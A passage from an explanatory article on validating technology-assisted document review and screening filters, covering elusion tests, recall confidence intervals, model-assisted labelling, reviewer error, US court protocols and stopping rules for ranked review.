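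*TensorBound* had required at least 95% of the filter's exclusions to be correct, and the filter passed easily, with a lower bound of 98.5%. But 5% of the 6,729 excluded records is 336, so a filter that only just met this standard could have missed 336 faults while finding 264, a recall of about 44%.

### Which pool to sample

Reviewers can estimate an upper limit on the number of misses with the least work by sampling only the excluded pool. To estimate recall, they also need the number of relevant items found, which they already have if they read everything above the cut-off. Otherwise, they can sample both pools, as in the worked example.

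The alternative is to draw one sample from the whole collection. In the 100,000-sentence example, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that this would take 431 labels to reach the same limit on missed mass as 300 labels from the excluded pool, because 30% of the draws would be items the filter kept, which cannot be misses. If the filter excluded only 20% of the collection, the whole-collection sample would have to be about five times as large as one from the excluded pool.

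Even so, Relativity recommends the whole-collection version to users who are unsure which to choose. It gives prevalence and recall as well as elusion, and late in a review it adds little work because reviewers have already coded most of the high-scoring documents in the sample. The software reuses those codes and, according to Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, assumes they are correct.

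Grossman and Cormack prefer to have everything in the sample judged afresh. Their sample has 2,400 documents: 400 that the review marked relevant, 400 that reviewers read and rejected, and 1,600 that the model excluded. The last group is the largest because relevant documents are rarest there. If all 1,600 turn out irrelevant, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for the elusion rate is 0.23%, while the one-sided formula above would give 0.19%. When a keyword search has narrowed the collection beforehand, they add 1,600 documents from what the search left out.

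### How wide an honest interval is

Recall estimated from two samples is a ratio of uncertain numbers, and the textbook margin of error works poorly for it. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which true recall is 25%. The retrieved pool has 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and the unretrieved pool has 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. With 100 documents sampled from each, estimated recall averages 31%. The sample from the larger pool contains about three relevant documents on average, and when it contains few or none, the estimate jumps towards 100%. Webber points out that people who use such estimates to evaluate their own work have a reason to keep the sample small, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a miss.

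The usual confidence interval for recall is the estimate plus or minus a margin based on the normal distribution. If the sample from the excluded pool contains no relevant documents, this gives a recall of 100% plus or minus zero. Webber tested nine methods on simulated collections, including a set modelled on large lawsuits. On that set, the normal method's "95%" intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. When the method was applied to a 2009 evaluation by the Text Retrieval Conference, a US government programme for testing search methods, the upper limit for one team's recall was 107%.

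Webber recommends a method that starts with a weak assumption about how many relevant documents each pool contains, which the data soon outweigh. For each pool, it uses the sample counts to calculate the probability of each possible number of relevant documents. It then draws one number for each pool at random according to those probabilities, calculates the recall they imply, and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. On the simulated lawsuits, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. For the team with the 107% limit, the method gave an interval of 45% to 93% around an estimate of 78%.

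Correct intervals were also wide, averaging 28 percentage points in the simulated lawsuits even though the two samples together averaged nearly 4,000 documents. Webber found that using about 20% of the labels on the retrieved pool and 80% on the unretrieved pool kept the width close to the minimum but worsened the estimate of precision.

Webber's intervals are designed to contain the true recall 95% of the time on average across many kinds of collection, but they may do so less often for a particular collection. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's bounds hold at least 95% of the time for every collection, which makes them more conservative. A team that only wants to know roughly how well its filter works can use Webber's method, but a regulator or an opposing party who has to rely on the number has more reason to ask for the guaranteed bound.

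### Several cut-offs, or several attempts

Teams often want the audit to help them choose a cut-off. In another example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, three versions of a filter send 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection to people, and the target is a missed mass of at most 1%. The auditors draw 300 items from each version's excluded pool and find nothing relevant. They want all three bounds to hold at once, so they allow each a third of the 5% error probability. The bounds on missed mass are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84%. The 15% version therefore fails to meet the target, and the team has to use the 30% version, which sends fewer items to people than the 38% version.

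They also prove the validity of a different procedure, which avoids splitting the error if the team fixes the target in advance. The auditors start with the version that sends the most items to people, then test more selective ones until one fails. Each version misses everything the previous one missed, and possibly more, so the team can choose wrongly only if the first version that truly fails to meet the target passes its test. That test has its own 5% error. With the same empty samples, the most selective version now has a bound of 0.85% and passes. The team would read 15% of the collection instead of 30% because it wrote down the target and the order of testing beforehand.

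Repeating a failed test makes a wrong pass more likely, because each new sample is another chance for a lucky result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice in which lawyers draw an elusion sample, return to reviewing if it contains any relevant documents, and later draw another, until a sample contains none. If the proportion of relevant documents in the pool stayed just at the limit, so that each test had a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong pass in five attempts would be 23%.

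Confidence sequences are intervals that remain valid however often the auditor looks at the results and whenever the auditor stops. They require a larger sample than a fixed-size design. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) used them to audit 30,908 image labels, of which 8.09% were wrong. Two versions of its method typically needed 1,394 and 1,539 checks to estimate this rate to within 2 percentage points. The usual formula gives about 740 checks for a fixed-size sample, but the auditor would need to know the approximate rate beforehand to plan it.

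### Aiming the sample at likely misses

Most items in a plain random sample of the exclusions are obviously irrelevant. Misses are probably more common just below the cut-off, so an audit can sample more heavily there. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a literature review, grouped the records a model had rejected by the model's stated confidence and sampled a larger share of the medium-confidence ones. Of 60 such records, 9 needed another look, and the re-screening that followed added 12 papers to the review. The high-confidence sample gave an upper bound of about 4% on the miss rate, and the team accepted that group's rejections without reading the rest. That bound is loose, because it allows about 40 misses for every 1,000 records in the group, and the whole review held 580 papers.

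Sampling more heavily from items that scored just below the cut-off makes the estimate more precise, but it can weaken the guarantee. Suppose 10,000 of 70,000 excluded items scored just below the cut-off and contained all 500 misses. A plain sample of 300 estimates the number of misses with a standard error (the typical error) of about 340. Taking 150 items from each group reduces this to about 180. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a guaranteed bound for divided samples, which is the sum of separate bounds for each group. If neither sample of 150 contained a miss, that bound would be about 2,000 misses, compared with 853 for a plain sample of 300 with no misses. The estimate becomes more precise because the other 60,000 items contain no misses, but 150 labels are only weak evidence of that.

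Instead of forming groups, an auditor can give every item its own chance of selection. Pinterest does this to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. The chance is proportional to

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

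and the calculation then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance, so that over-sampling risky content does not inflate the result. The constant ensures that even content with a score near zero can enter the sample. Without it, the estimate would leave out any violations that the scoring model had failed to notice.

Using the model's scores to choose which items to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In an experiment on monitoring a classifier, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compared several ways of choosing items. With 200 labels, sampling in proportion to the square root of the model's score cut the error measure from 48.4 under random sampling to 3.9. A method that divided the items into groups and adjusted the sampling along the way reduced it only to 42.3. Sampling by score gave a smaller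 error with 100 labels than random sampling did with 600.

These gains depend on the scores being informative about the items that matter. A sampled item that had a small chance of selection gets a large weight. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which checked software that removes signs of race from documents used in charging decisions, had a person read 78 of 2,081 short documents and 25 of 2,798 long ones. Each long document in the sample stood for about 140, so one more error in a long document could shift the estimate by nearly 3% of the collection. In an elusion test, the items the filter excluded most confidently get the heaviest weights. If the filter has a blind spot like the one in Blair and Maron's study, where people avoided the word "accident", the sample will probably contain none of the affected documents, and the estimate will look low and precise.

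### Letting a model do some of the labelling

A language model can label far more of the excluded pool than people can. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) reports paying $4.51 for predictions on 25,996 essays. Prediction-powered inference is a way to use such labels without trusting them. In its simplest form,

estimate = share of the pool that the model marks relevant + average of (human label − model label) in a random sample

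Suppose the model marks 0.5% of 80,000 excluded items as relevant. People check a random 2,000 of them and find that six are relevant, while the model had marked ten. The correction is (6 − 10)/2,000, or −0.2 percentage points, so the estimated elusion rate is 0.3%, or 240 items. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate has no systematic error even if the model's labels do. The full formula also includes an adjustable weight on the model's labels, and a suitable choice makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

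The improvement is often modest. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) added a language model's judgements to 30 human ones when measuring the quality of search results. This cut the standard error by 21%, about as much as 18 more human judgements would have. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that dividing the items into groups saves the most human work when the model agrees closely with people in one large group and poorly elsewhere. An excluded pool may well fit this pattern, with many plainly irrelevant items and a small doubtful group. But the best division depends on where the model makes mistakes, and, as *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* points out, nobody can observe those mistakes until people have labelled some items.

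When misses are rare, a sample may again contain none. If people check 300 items and agree with the model on all of them, the correction is zero and appears to have no uncertainty. By the rule of three, relevant items that the model overlooks could still make up as much as 1% of the pool.

Pinterest goes further and lets a language model label the whole daily sample, with people checking its quality. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut costs more than tenfold compared with human review. They also show that when violations are rare, the main danger is false alarms by the labelling model. If 0.1% of items are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of everything it flags is innocent, and the measured rate is nearly double the true one. The standard correction is

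true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (model's recall − false alarm rate)

With a recall of 90%, the measured rate would be 0.19%, and the formula corrects it to 0.1%. The correction works only if the team knows the false alarm rate very accurately. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is no more than 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 human-labeled irrelevant items with no false alarms among them.

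In an elusion test, another remedy takes less work. The labelling model will probably flag only a small part of the excluded pool, so people can read everything it flags and discard the false alarms. This doesn't catch relevant items that both the filter and the labelling model miss. Estimating how many there are requires human labels on a random sample of the unflagged items.

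## When the human reviewers are wrong: errors that an elusion test cannot see

A filter can pass a relevant item to a reviewer who then marks it irrelevant. The review loses the item just as if the filter had excluded it, but an elusion test cannot detect the loss because the item is not in the excluded pool. Such losses can be large. In the studies described earlier, individual screeners found only 47% to 90% of the eligible research.

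### How a review loses what the filter found

In the earlier collection of 100,000 items, the filter passes 800 of the 1,000 relevant items to people and excludes 200. Suppose the reviewers recognise 80% of the relevant items they read. They find 640 and reject 160, so the recall of the whole review is

0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64

An elusion test with correct labels and a large sample would find about 200 misses, which gives a recall of 640 / (640 + 200), or 76%. If the same reviewers judge the elusion sample and again recognise only 80% of the relevant items, they will estimate about 160 misses and a recall of 640 / (640 + 160), or 80%. That is the filter's recall, but the recall of the whole review is 64%, so a lawyer who reports 80% for the review overstates it by 16 points.

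A wrong rejection can also cause further misses. In continuous active learning, the form of TAR in which the model retrains as people review, each decision becomes a training example. When a reviewer rejects a relevant document, the model may give similar documents lower scores, and some may end up in the excluded pool. An elusion sample can catch those, but only if its reviewers do not repeat the original mistake.

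### Sampling what people rejected

The remedy is to sample the reviewers' decisions as well as the filter's. Douglas Forrest, a consultant on electronic evidence, gives a hypothetical example in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for the specialist association ACEDS. In it, people have read 1,000,000 of a collection's 5,000,000 documents.

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Not reviewed |
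|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The estimates in the last row add up to 605,000. Forrest's printed table gives 530,000, which is a slip, but the recall calculation uses the right total. With only the elusion sample, the team would take all 250,000 documents marked relevant at face value:

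recall = 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

With all three samples, the result is less than half as high:

recall = 225,000 / 605,000 = 37%

Nearly all the difference comes from the documents reviewers rejected. Correcting only for the 25,000 they wrongly accepted would lower the recall estimate from 76% to 74%. The example is also extreme in assuming that 40% of the rejected documents were relevant. If the figure were 5%, the reviewers would have rejected 37,500 relevant documents and recall would be 66%, still ten points below the elusion-only estimate.

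This design follows an order that Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert issued in January 2018 in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Maura Grossman, whose work with Gordon Cormack appears throughout this subject, wrote it as special master, an expert whom the court appoints to handle part of a case. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, the party draws 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody reviewed, and mixes them into one blind set for an expert on the case to judge. The order requires this even when people have read every document without a model.

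### Six searches in an Irish lawsuit

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) tested the two methods in a live lawsuit over the failure of an Irish insurance company, with about $1 billion at stake. Ten experienced barristers searched 169,000 documents for material on ten broad topics. They used two tools, one that Grossman and Cormack had developed and one from a leading commercial provider, which Forrest identifies as Relativity. Grossman and Cormack are two of the study's five authors, and the team wanted to convince the court that their tool would do no worse than the one the other side was using.

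For the commercial tool, the barristers ran the elusion test its provider recommends, and independent reviewers then judged the same samples again. The team also drew a much broader sample from eleven groups of documents, defined by which tool had found them and how the barristers had marked them. This sample included documents the barristers had rejected, and an independent reviewer judged it blind. The lawsuit settled before the team could finish reviewing the broader sample for four of the topics.

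The next table shows the commercial tool's estimated recall for the other six. The last column comes from *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a companion paper on the same reviews by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues.

| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reviewers | Broad blind sample, O'Halloran and colleagues | Broad blind sample, Harbison and colleagues |
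|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

In the main paper, the barristers' own elusion test gave a higher figure than the broad sample in five of the six topics, by 16 to 36 points, and a lower one in topic 4. The average overstatement across all six was about 19 points, or 13 on the companion paper's figures. The two papers' figures differ most for topic 3, where the gap is 20 points in the main paper and one point in the companion.

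The printed recall formula is another reason for caution. It adds up the relevant documents in the samples but includes no step for scaling each group to its full size. Without that step the figures would be unreliable, though the team says it followed the *Broiler Chicken* method, which does scale them.

O'Halloran and colleagues blame the gaps partly on the barristers' interest in passing their own test. Harbison and colleagues add that people who judge an elusion sample apply a stricter standard than they did during the review, because each relevant document they find lowers the result. The table gives this only partial support. When other reviewers judged the same elusion samples, the average barely changed, from 70% to 69%, so self-interest cannot be the main cause unless the new reviewers were equally strict. Results for individual topics, however, moved by up to 51 points in either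 direction, so an elusion result can depend heavily on who reads the sample.

The evidence from O'Halloran and colleagues supports the view that nobody should calculate the recall of a whole review from an elusion sample alone. It does not support abandoning the elusion test altogether, as they want lawyers to do. The broad sample they recommend itself includes 1,600 documents that neither tool had sent to a reviewer.

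The companion paper also shows how reviewers' decisions diverge. On topic 5, four barristers reviewed similar batches at about the same pace. By the 35th batch, one was marking 3% of the documents relevant, two were marking 25% and 59%, and the fourth was still marking 100%. Harbison and colleagues explain that some reviewers had developed their own idea of relevance, often from earlier documents or from phrases they had wrongly learned to associate with it, even though their briefing notes contained the correct definition. Each pair of reviewers shared 10% of their documents as a check, which revealed the drift quickly but did not stop it.

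Drift may also affect the model. O'Halloran and colleagues expect both tools to tolerate some inconsistency, but they suspect that contradictory decisions early in a review make it harder for a model to find similar relevant documents later.

### 100% by one test and 64% by another

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a study in which the two methods differed even more. *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary by the legal technology analyst Cameron, describes the set-up. The study used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. A team of 24 people reviewed the documents with Relativity's active learning tool, and one lawyer classified the same documents with Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR for Review.

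The team found no relevant documents in its elusion sample, so it estimated its recall at 100%. An expert then judged a random 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how either method had classified them, and marked 73 relevant. By the expert's judgments, the team's recall was 64%. Redgrave, whom Forrest quotes, attributes the gap to contract reviewers who wrongly rejected relevant documents, which an elusion sample does not include. The team may also have missed relevant documents in the elusion sample, since reviewers who overlook a third of the relevant documents in the main review will probably overlook some there too.

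The generative AI tool reached 88% recall. *Results Are In*, a summary by Keeling, one of the study's authors, reports that the tool took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. Its precision was lower, at 29% against 39%. With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% confidence intervals for recall are roughly 52% to 75% for the team and 78% to 94% for the tool, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 88% is the share of relevant documents that the tool flagged, so the final recall will be lower if people then review those documents and reject some of the relevant ones.

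The companies involved had an interest in the result. Relativity sells both tools, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* offers the study for download and calls it independent. Keeling's summary is on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi, which hosted the data and supplied the 24 reviewers, calls itself neutral in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) and says its reviewers did not know they were part of a study. That makes deliberate underperformance unlikely, but one team's work on one difficult question cannot show how reviewers usually perform. Cameron notes that Redgrave itself limits the 64% to this team and set-up.

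Cameron's main criticism concerns the expert. After the blind reading, Redgrave showed the expert the tool's reasoning for 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had marked relevant. He changed ten of them to relevant and six to "borderline". If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. No second expert checked whether his changes were correct or he had merely been persuaded by the tool's reasoning. Nor did anyone test whether reading that reasoning could also have led him to reject documents he had marked relevant.

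The one-sided check makes the tool look better. Accepting the ten changes raises the tool's recall from 88% to about 89%, because it had flagged all ten. The team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found. Nobody re-examined the roughly 780 documents that both the expert and the tool had rejected. If 15 of those were relevant, the tool's recall would fall to about 76%.

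### What courts have required

In a US lawsuit, the party producing documents usually wants to choose how to validate its own review. It knows its files and pays for the work, and the rules do not require a perfect search. The requesting party sees only what the other side hands over, so it wants a test that can reveal mistakes by the other side's reviewers as well as by its software.

Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh weighed these positions in April 2025, in consolidated lawsuits over insulin prices. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* describes the ruling. Express Scripts, a defendant, proposed an elusion test on a pool that excluded documents already put through its quality control. The plaintiffs wanted samples from all documents subject to TAR.

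Judge Singh was reluctant to impose a requesting party's methods and accepted that the producing party is generally best placed to choose how it searches. But Express Scripts had to show that its validation was reasonable, and she found that its plan risked "opaque and potentially unreliable" recall figures. She ordered the company to follow the *Broiler Chicken* procedure.

On most other points, she gave Express Scripts the flexibility it wanted. The plaintiffs had asked for a rule pausing the review once batches contained 10% or fewer relevant documents, but she left the stopping point to be settled during the work. She accepted the company's commitment to aim for recall of 70% or more, without making that target binding. She also declined, for the time being, to make the company reveal which group each relevant document in the validation sample came from.

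The parties had also argued about whether to train the model on reviewers' mistakes. Express Scripts wanted the option to train only on decisions that had passed quality control once the review was in its late stages. This could keep some errors out of the training data, but Grossman had advised against "cherry-picking" the examples. Judge Singh required the company to use all reviewers' decisions for most of the review and to notify the plaintiffs before using only some of them. If the plaintiffs objected, the company would have to wait for a ruling.

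The same question came up a year earlier in the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers. According to Forrest, the court rejected Uber's plan to rely on an elusion sample and required the same three groups and sample sizes as in *Broiler Chicken*. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both the Uber and insulin cases. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a March 2024 order in the Uber case that required disclosure of recall and prevalence but set no minimum for either.

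In 2026 the argument came up again in an antitrust case against the pricing company Zelis and several large US health insurers. In June the two sides filed competing protocols that differed on validation, among other things. The *Joint Progress Report* (2026) records that they had reached agreement by 20 July. The agreed sample contains 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they rejected and 1,200 that the model excluded, and lawyers who know the case judge all 2,000 blind. Recall of 70% creates a presumption that the review is complete, but the parties must also consider how new and important the missed documents are. A producing party that finds the sample sizes unduly burdensome can negotiate smaller ones, or go to the court if that fails.

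The *[Proposed] Stipulated Order Regarding Use of Technology Assisted Review* (2025), an agreement in an earlier case against the insurer Cigna, also requires experts to sample the documents that reviewers rejected. It sets a presumption that 75% recall is reasonable. The producing party may run elusion tests privately beforehand, so it can use them as a low-effort check on progress without presenting them as proof.

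The wider sample adds proportionally less work in larger cases. The *Broiler Chicken* design adds 1,000 documents to an elusion sample of 2,000. An expert would need between three and four days to review them at 300 documents a day, the pace that O'Halloran and colleagues give for an average reviewer. In Forrest's example, where people had already read a million documents, the extra 1,000 would add 0.1% to the reading. In a case where they had read only 10,000, the full sample of 3,000 would add 30%, and the objection would be stronger. A larger expense may follow if the wider sample reveals low recall, because the producing party then has to review more documents, but that expense results from the poor review rather than the sample.

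Ahmadia and colleagues usually prefer a simple random sample of the whole collection to sampling each group separately, because it is easier to design and explain. It also catches reviewers' mistakes, but it is often less precise. In Forrest's example, a simple random sample of 3,000 documents would estimate recall with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 for the three-group sample. The simple sample is less precise because it would take about 2,400 documents from the unreviewed pool and only 450 from the rejected documents, where most of the misses are.

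### When the experts disagree

All these designs treat an expert's judgement as the truth, yet experts often disagree. In the Irish reviews, paired barristers with the same briefing agreed on 56% to 97% of the documents they both read. Solicitors who knew the case well checked some of these shared documents and agreed with the barristers 69% to 93% of the time, about as often as the barristers agreed with each other on the same topics.

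Many of the disagreements were serious. Harbison and colleagues had pairs of reviewers grade documents for topic 4 on a four-point scale, and in 20% of cases one reviewer called the document relevant and the other called it irrelevant.

Two reviewers can also agree on most of a collection while disagreeing about which documents are relevant. If each marks 5% of the collection relevant but they never choose the same document, they still agree on 90% of it. Harbison and colleagues therefore also look at agreement on relevant documents, which they say rarely exceeds 70%.

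Suppose two experts each mark 1,000 documents relevant, but agree on only 700 of them. If the first expert reads the entire collection without a filter and the second judges the result, measured recall will be 70%. Swapping the experts gives the same answer. A filter that perfectly reproduced the first expert's decisions would also score 70%, and no improvement to the model could raise it. For questions this ambiguous, a target of 95% has little meaning, and even 75% may be unachievable unless the experts first agree on a clearer definition of relevance.

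Ambiguity can also raise measured recall. The definition of topic 6 in the Irish study was so vague that reviewers of the elusion samples could justify marking almost every document as not relevant. The two readings gave recall of 98% and 100%.

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, conclude that recall is valid only when the people who measure it judge independently of the review, and that it is most useful for comparing methods. If the same expert judges two methods blind on the same documents, an unusually strict or generous standard affects both, so the ranking of the methods may be reliable even if neither recall figure is. The Redgrave results are best read the same way, as stronger evidence for the advantage of 88% over 64% than for either figure.

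Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that, after judging the sample blind, experts should look again at every document where they disree with the original review. They may change their decisions but must log each change. This can correct real mistakes, and it is fairer than Redgrave's second look because it covers disagreements in both directions. But the original decisions may also influence the experts who are checking them. Reporting recall before and after the second look would show how much the result depends on it.

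### Correcting a bound for missed items

The bounds described so far assume correct audit labels, but if a team knows that its auditors recognise at least a certain share of relevant items, it can allow for the rest. Let *s* be the lowest share of the relevant items in the excluded pool that the auditors would recognise. They will then mark at least *s* × the elusion rate of the pool as relevant. If the sample shows that they would mark no more than a share *u*, it follows that

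elusion rate ≤ *u* / *s*

In the earlier example, the auditors marked nothing relevant in a sample of 300 from the 80,000 excluded items, so *u* is about 1% at 95% confidence. If they recognise at least 80% of relevant items, the limit on the elusion rate rises to 1.24%, and the limit on misses in the pool rises from 795 to 994. To restore the 1% limit, the team would need a sample of 373 items with none marked relevant, instead of 299. False alarms do not invalidate this limit, because they only make *u* larger.

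The same figure can limit what the reviewers lost in the main review. If they correctly found 800 relevant items and recognised at least 80% of those they read, they rejected at most 200. The guaranteed recall of the whole process is therefore

800 / (800 + 200 + 994) = 40%

The uncorrected calculation gave 50%.

Three-group sampling removes part of this problem without any correction. If a single expert judges all three groups and overlooks the same share of relevant documents in each, every count shrinks by the same proportion and the recall estimate doesn't change. But the documents that the review missed are probably harder to recognise than those it found. Suppose true recall is 70%, and the expert recognises 95% of the relevant documents that the review found but only 70% of those it missed. For every 1,000 relevant documents, the expert would label as relevant 665 that the review found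 and 210 that it missed, giving an estimated recall of 76%.

It is hard to establish *s*, the share of relevant documents that the auditors recognise. A team can mix documents it already knows to be relevant into the audit and count how many the auditors recognise. If they recognise 90 of 100, *s* could still be as low as 82%. The team also has to divide its 5% error allowance between this limit and the one from the elusion sample. With both limits taken into account, a sample of 300 in which the auditors find nothing relevant shows only that the elusion rate is at most about 1.5%.

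The planted documents also have to be as hard to recognise as the ones the review missed. Teams usually take them from documents that someone has already found, which are likely to be easier. If they are, *s* is too high for the excluded pool, and the corrected limit is still too low.

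## Deciding when to stop reviewing a ranked list

When reviewers work down a ranked list, the excluded pool is everything they haven't reviewed when they stop, so the stopping point determines recall. Stopping too early misses relevant items, while stopping too late wastes the work that the ranking was meant to save.

*When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) explains why the decision is hard. Even if a model ranked every relevant document above every irrelevant one, reviewers reading from the top could not know that they had found all the relevant documents unless they read the rest. A random sample would tell them roughly how many relevant documents the collection holds, but it would find few of them. A stopping rule must therefore either estimate how many relevant documents remain from those already read or have reviewers read a random sample as well.

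### Stopping when relevant items become rare

The most popular stopping rules are heuristics, such as stopping after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. *Preconditions Contributing to Interprofessional Collaboration in the Management of COPD* required screening at least 200 records and then reaching 50 irrelevant ones in a row. One researcher then repeated the screening with different settings. *Digital and Blended Lifestyle Interventions for Preschool-Aged Children and Families* required screening 10% of the records and then reaching 150 irrelevant ones in a row.

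A run of 50 irrelevant records is weak evidence by itself. If the 50 were a random sample of the unread records, almost 6% of the unread records could still be relevant, or nearly 600 out of 10,000. If the ranking is good, the true share is much lower, because records further down are less likely to be relevant than those 50. But the team cannot check that the ranking is good without reading further.

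Rankings often fail in a way that makes these rules unreliable. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, observed long stretches without a relevant record, followed by a new cluster of relevant ones. They suspect the model keeps prioritizing one kind of relevant record until another turns up. *Strategizing AI utilization for psychological literature screening* points out that the same rule can stop a review too early when the ranking is poor and too late when it is good.

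No single number of consecutive irrelevant records works as a stopping rule for every review. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, simulated 35,000 screenings on five completed reviews and measured the longest run of irrelevant records between two relevant ones. In one review the longest run averaged 2% of the dataset, or about 100 records. In another it averaged 31%, or about 900 records, and the longest in any simulation was 61%. Reading a fixed percentage of the list did no better, since finding every relevant study took 3% of the records on average in one review and 77% in another.

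Kempny and colleagues also describe a real review of 35,353 records in which the team stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, leaving about 32,500 unread. The team later checked the reference lists of its included studies and found more relevant records among the unread ones.

Other heuristics use the rate of finds over a longer stretch of the list. The knee method, which Cormack and Grossman designed for a recall target of 70%, locates the bend where relevant documents start to become rarer. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, once the review has found 150 relevant documents, it may stop when the rate of finds after the bend is a sixth of the rate before it. If 8% of the documents before the bend were relevant, the review could stop when the later rate fell to about 1.3%. With fewer finds, the method requires a sharper drop.

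The team can use the falling rate to estimate how many more documents it must review to find another relevant one. If 1% of recent documents were relevant, that will take about 100 more. This can justify stopping because further review would be too expensive, but it doesn't show what recall the team has reached.

### Predicting what remains

A second family of rules fits a statistical model to the documents already read and uses it to predict how many relevant ones remain. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, fit a declining curve to the rate at which relevant documents turn up and extend it to the end of the list. The area under the extended part is the expected number of relevant documents still unread. They use the Poisson distribution to allow for chance, and stop when the relevant documents already found reach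 the target share of the estimated total.

Suppose reviewers have read 20,000 of 100,000 documents and found 800 relevant ones. The rate of relevant documents is now 2%, and the fitted curve halves it every 5,000 documents. The curve predicts about 144 more relevant documents, or at most 164 with the allowance, so estimated recall is at least 83%. But the documents read so far cannot rule out that the rate will stop falling at 0.5%, in which case about 458 relevant documents would remain and recall would be only 64%.

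The method worked fairly well with a strong ranking. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam set a target of 90% recall and tested it on three collections of medical reviews. It reached the target in 83% to 97% of the reviews, after reading 14% to 21% of the documents on average. On rankings of mixed quality that research teams had submitted to a 2017 evaluation, it reached the target in only 35% of cases, and recall averaged 70%. A more slowly declining curve raised the success rate to 84% but required reading 69% of the documents, compared with the 47% needed to stop at exactly the right moment.

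The method also has a confidence setting, but it does not guarantee that a review will reach its target. Lowering the setting from 80% to 20% only reduced the share of reviews that reached the 90% target from 90% to 87%.

Another way to predict the remainder is to add up the model's relevance scores. If the model gives each of 10,000 unread documents a 1% chance of being relevant, the estimate is 100 relevant documents. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* found that the estimate was usually too high on easy topics and too low on hard ones, so reviews of hard topics stopped too early. A more cautious version, which waits until the lower end of a confidence interval reaches the target, reduced the problem.

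### The bias from checking repeatedly

Random sampling removes the dependence on the model, but teams can easily misuse it. One common method is to estimate the total number of relevant documents from an initial sample and stop after finding 95% of that number. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives an example with 20,000 documents, of which 500 are relevant. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 25 relevant documents on average. If it contains fewer, the estimated total is too low and the team stops before it reaches 95% recall. This happens 48% of the time. In more than half of the remaining cases, the estimate is so high that the team never reaches 95% of it and reads the whole collection.

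A more sophisticated method estimates recall from a random sample that reviewers label before the main review. Estimated recall is the share of the sample's relevant documents that the main review has found. If the sample contains ten relevant documents and the review has found eight of them, estimated recall is 80%. Many teams check this estimate after every batch and stop the first time it reaches the target.

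Stopping as soon as estimated recall reaches the target tends to overstate recall, a problem statisticians call sequential bias. At any point chosen in advance, the estimate is on average as likely to be too high as too low. But the team stops when the estimate has just risen to the target, and at such moments it tends to be too high.

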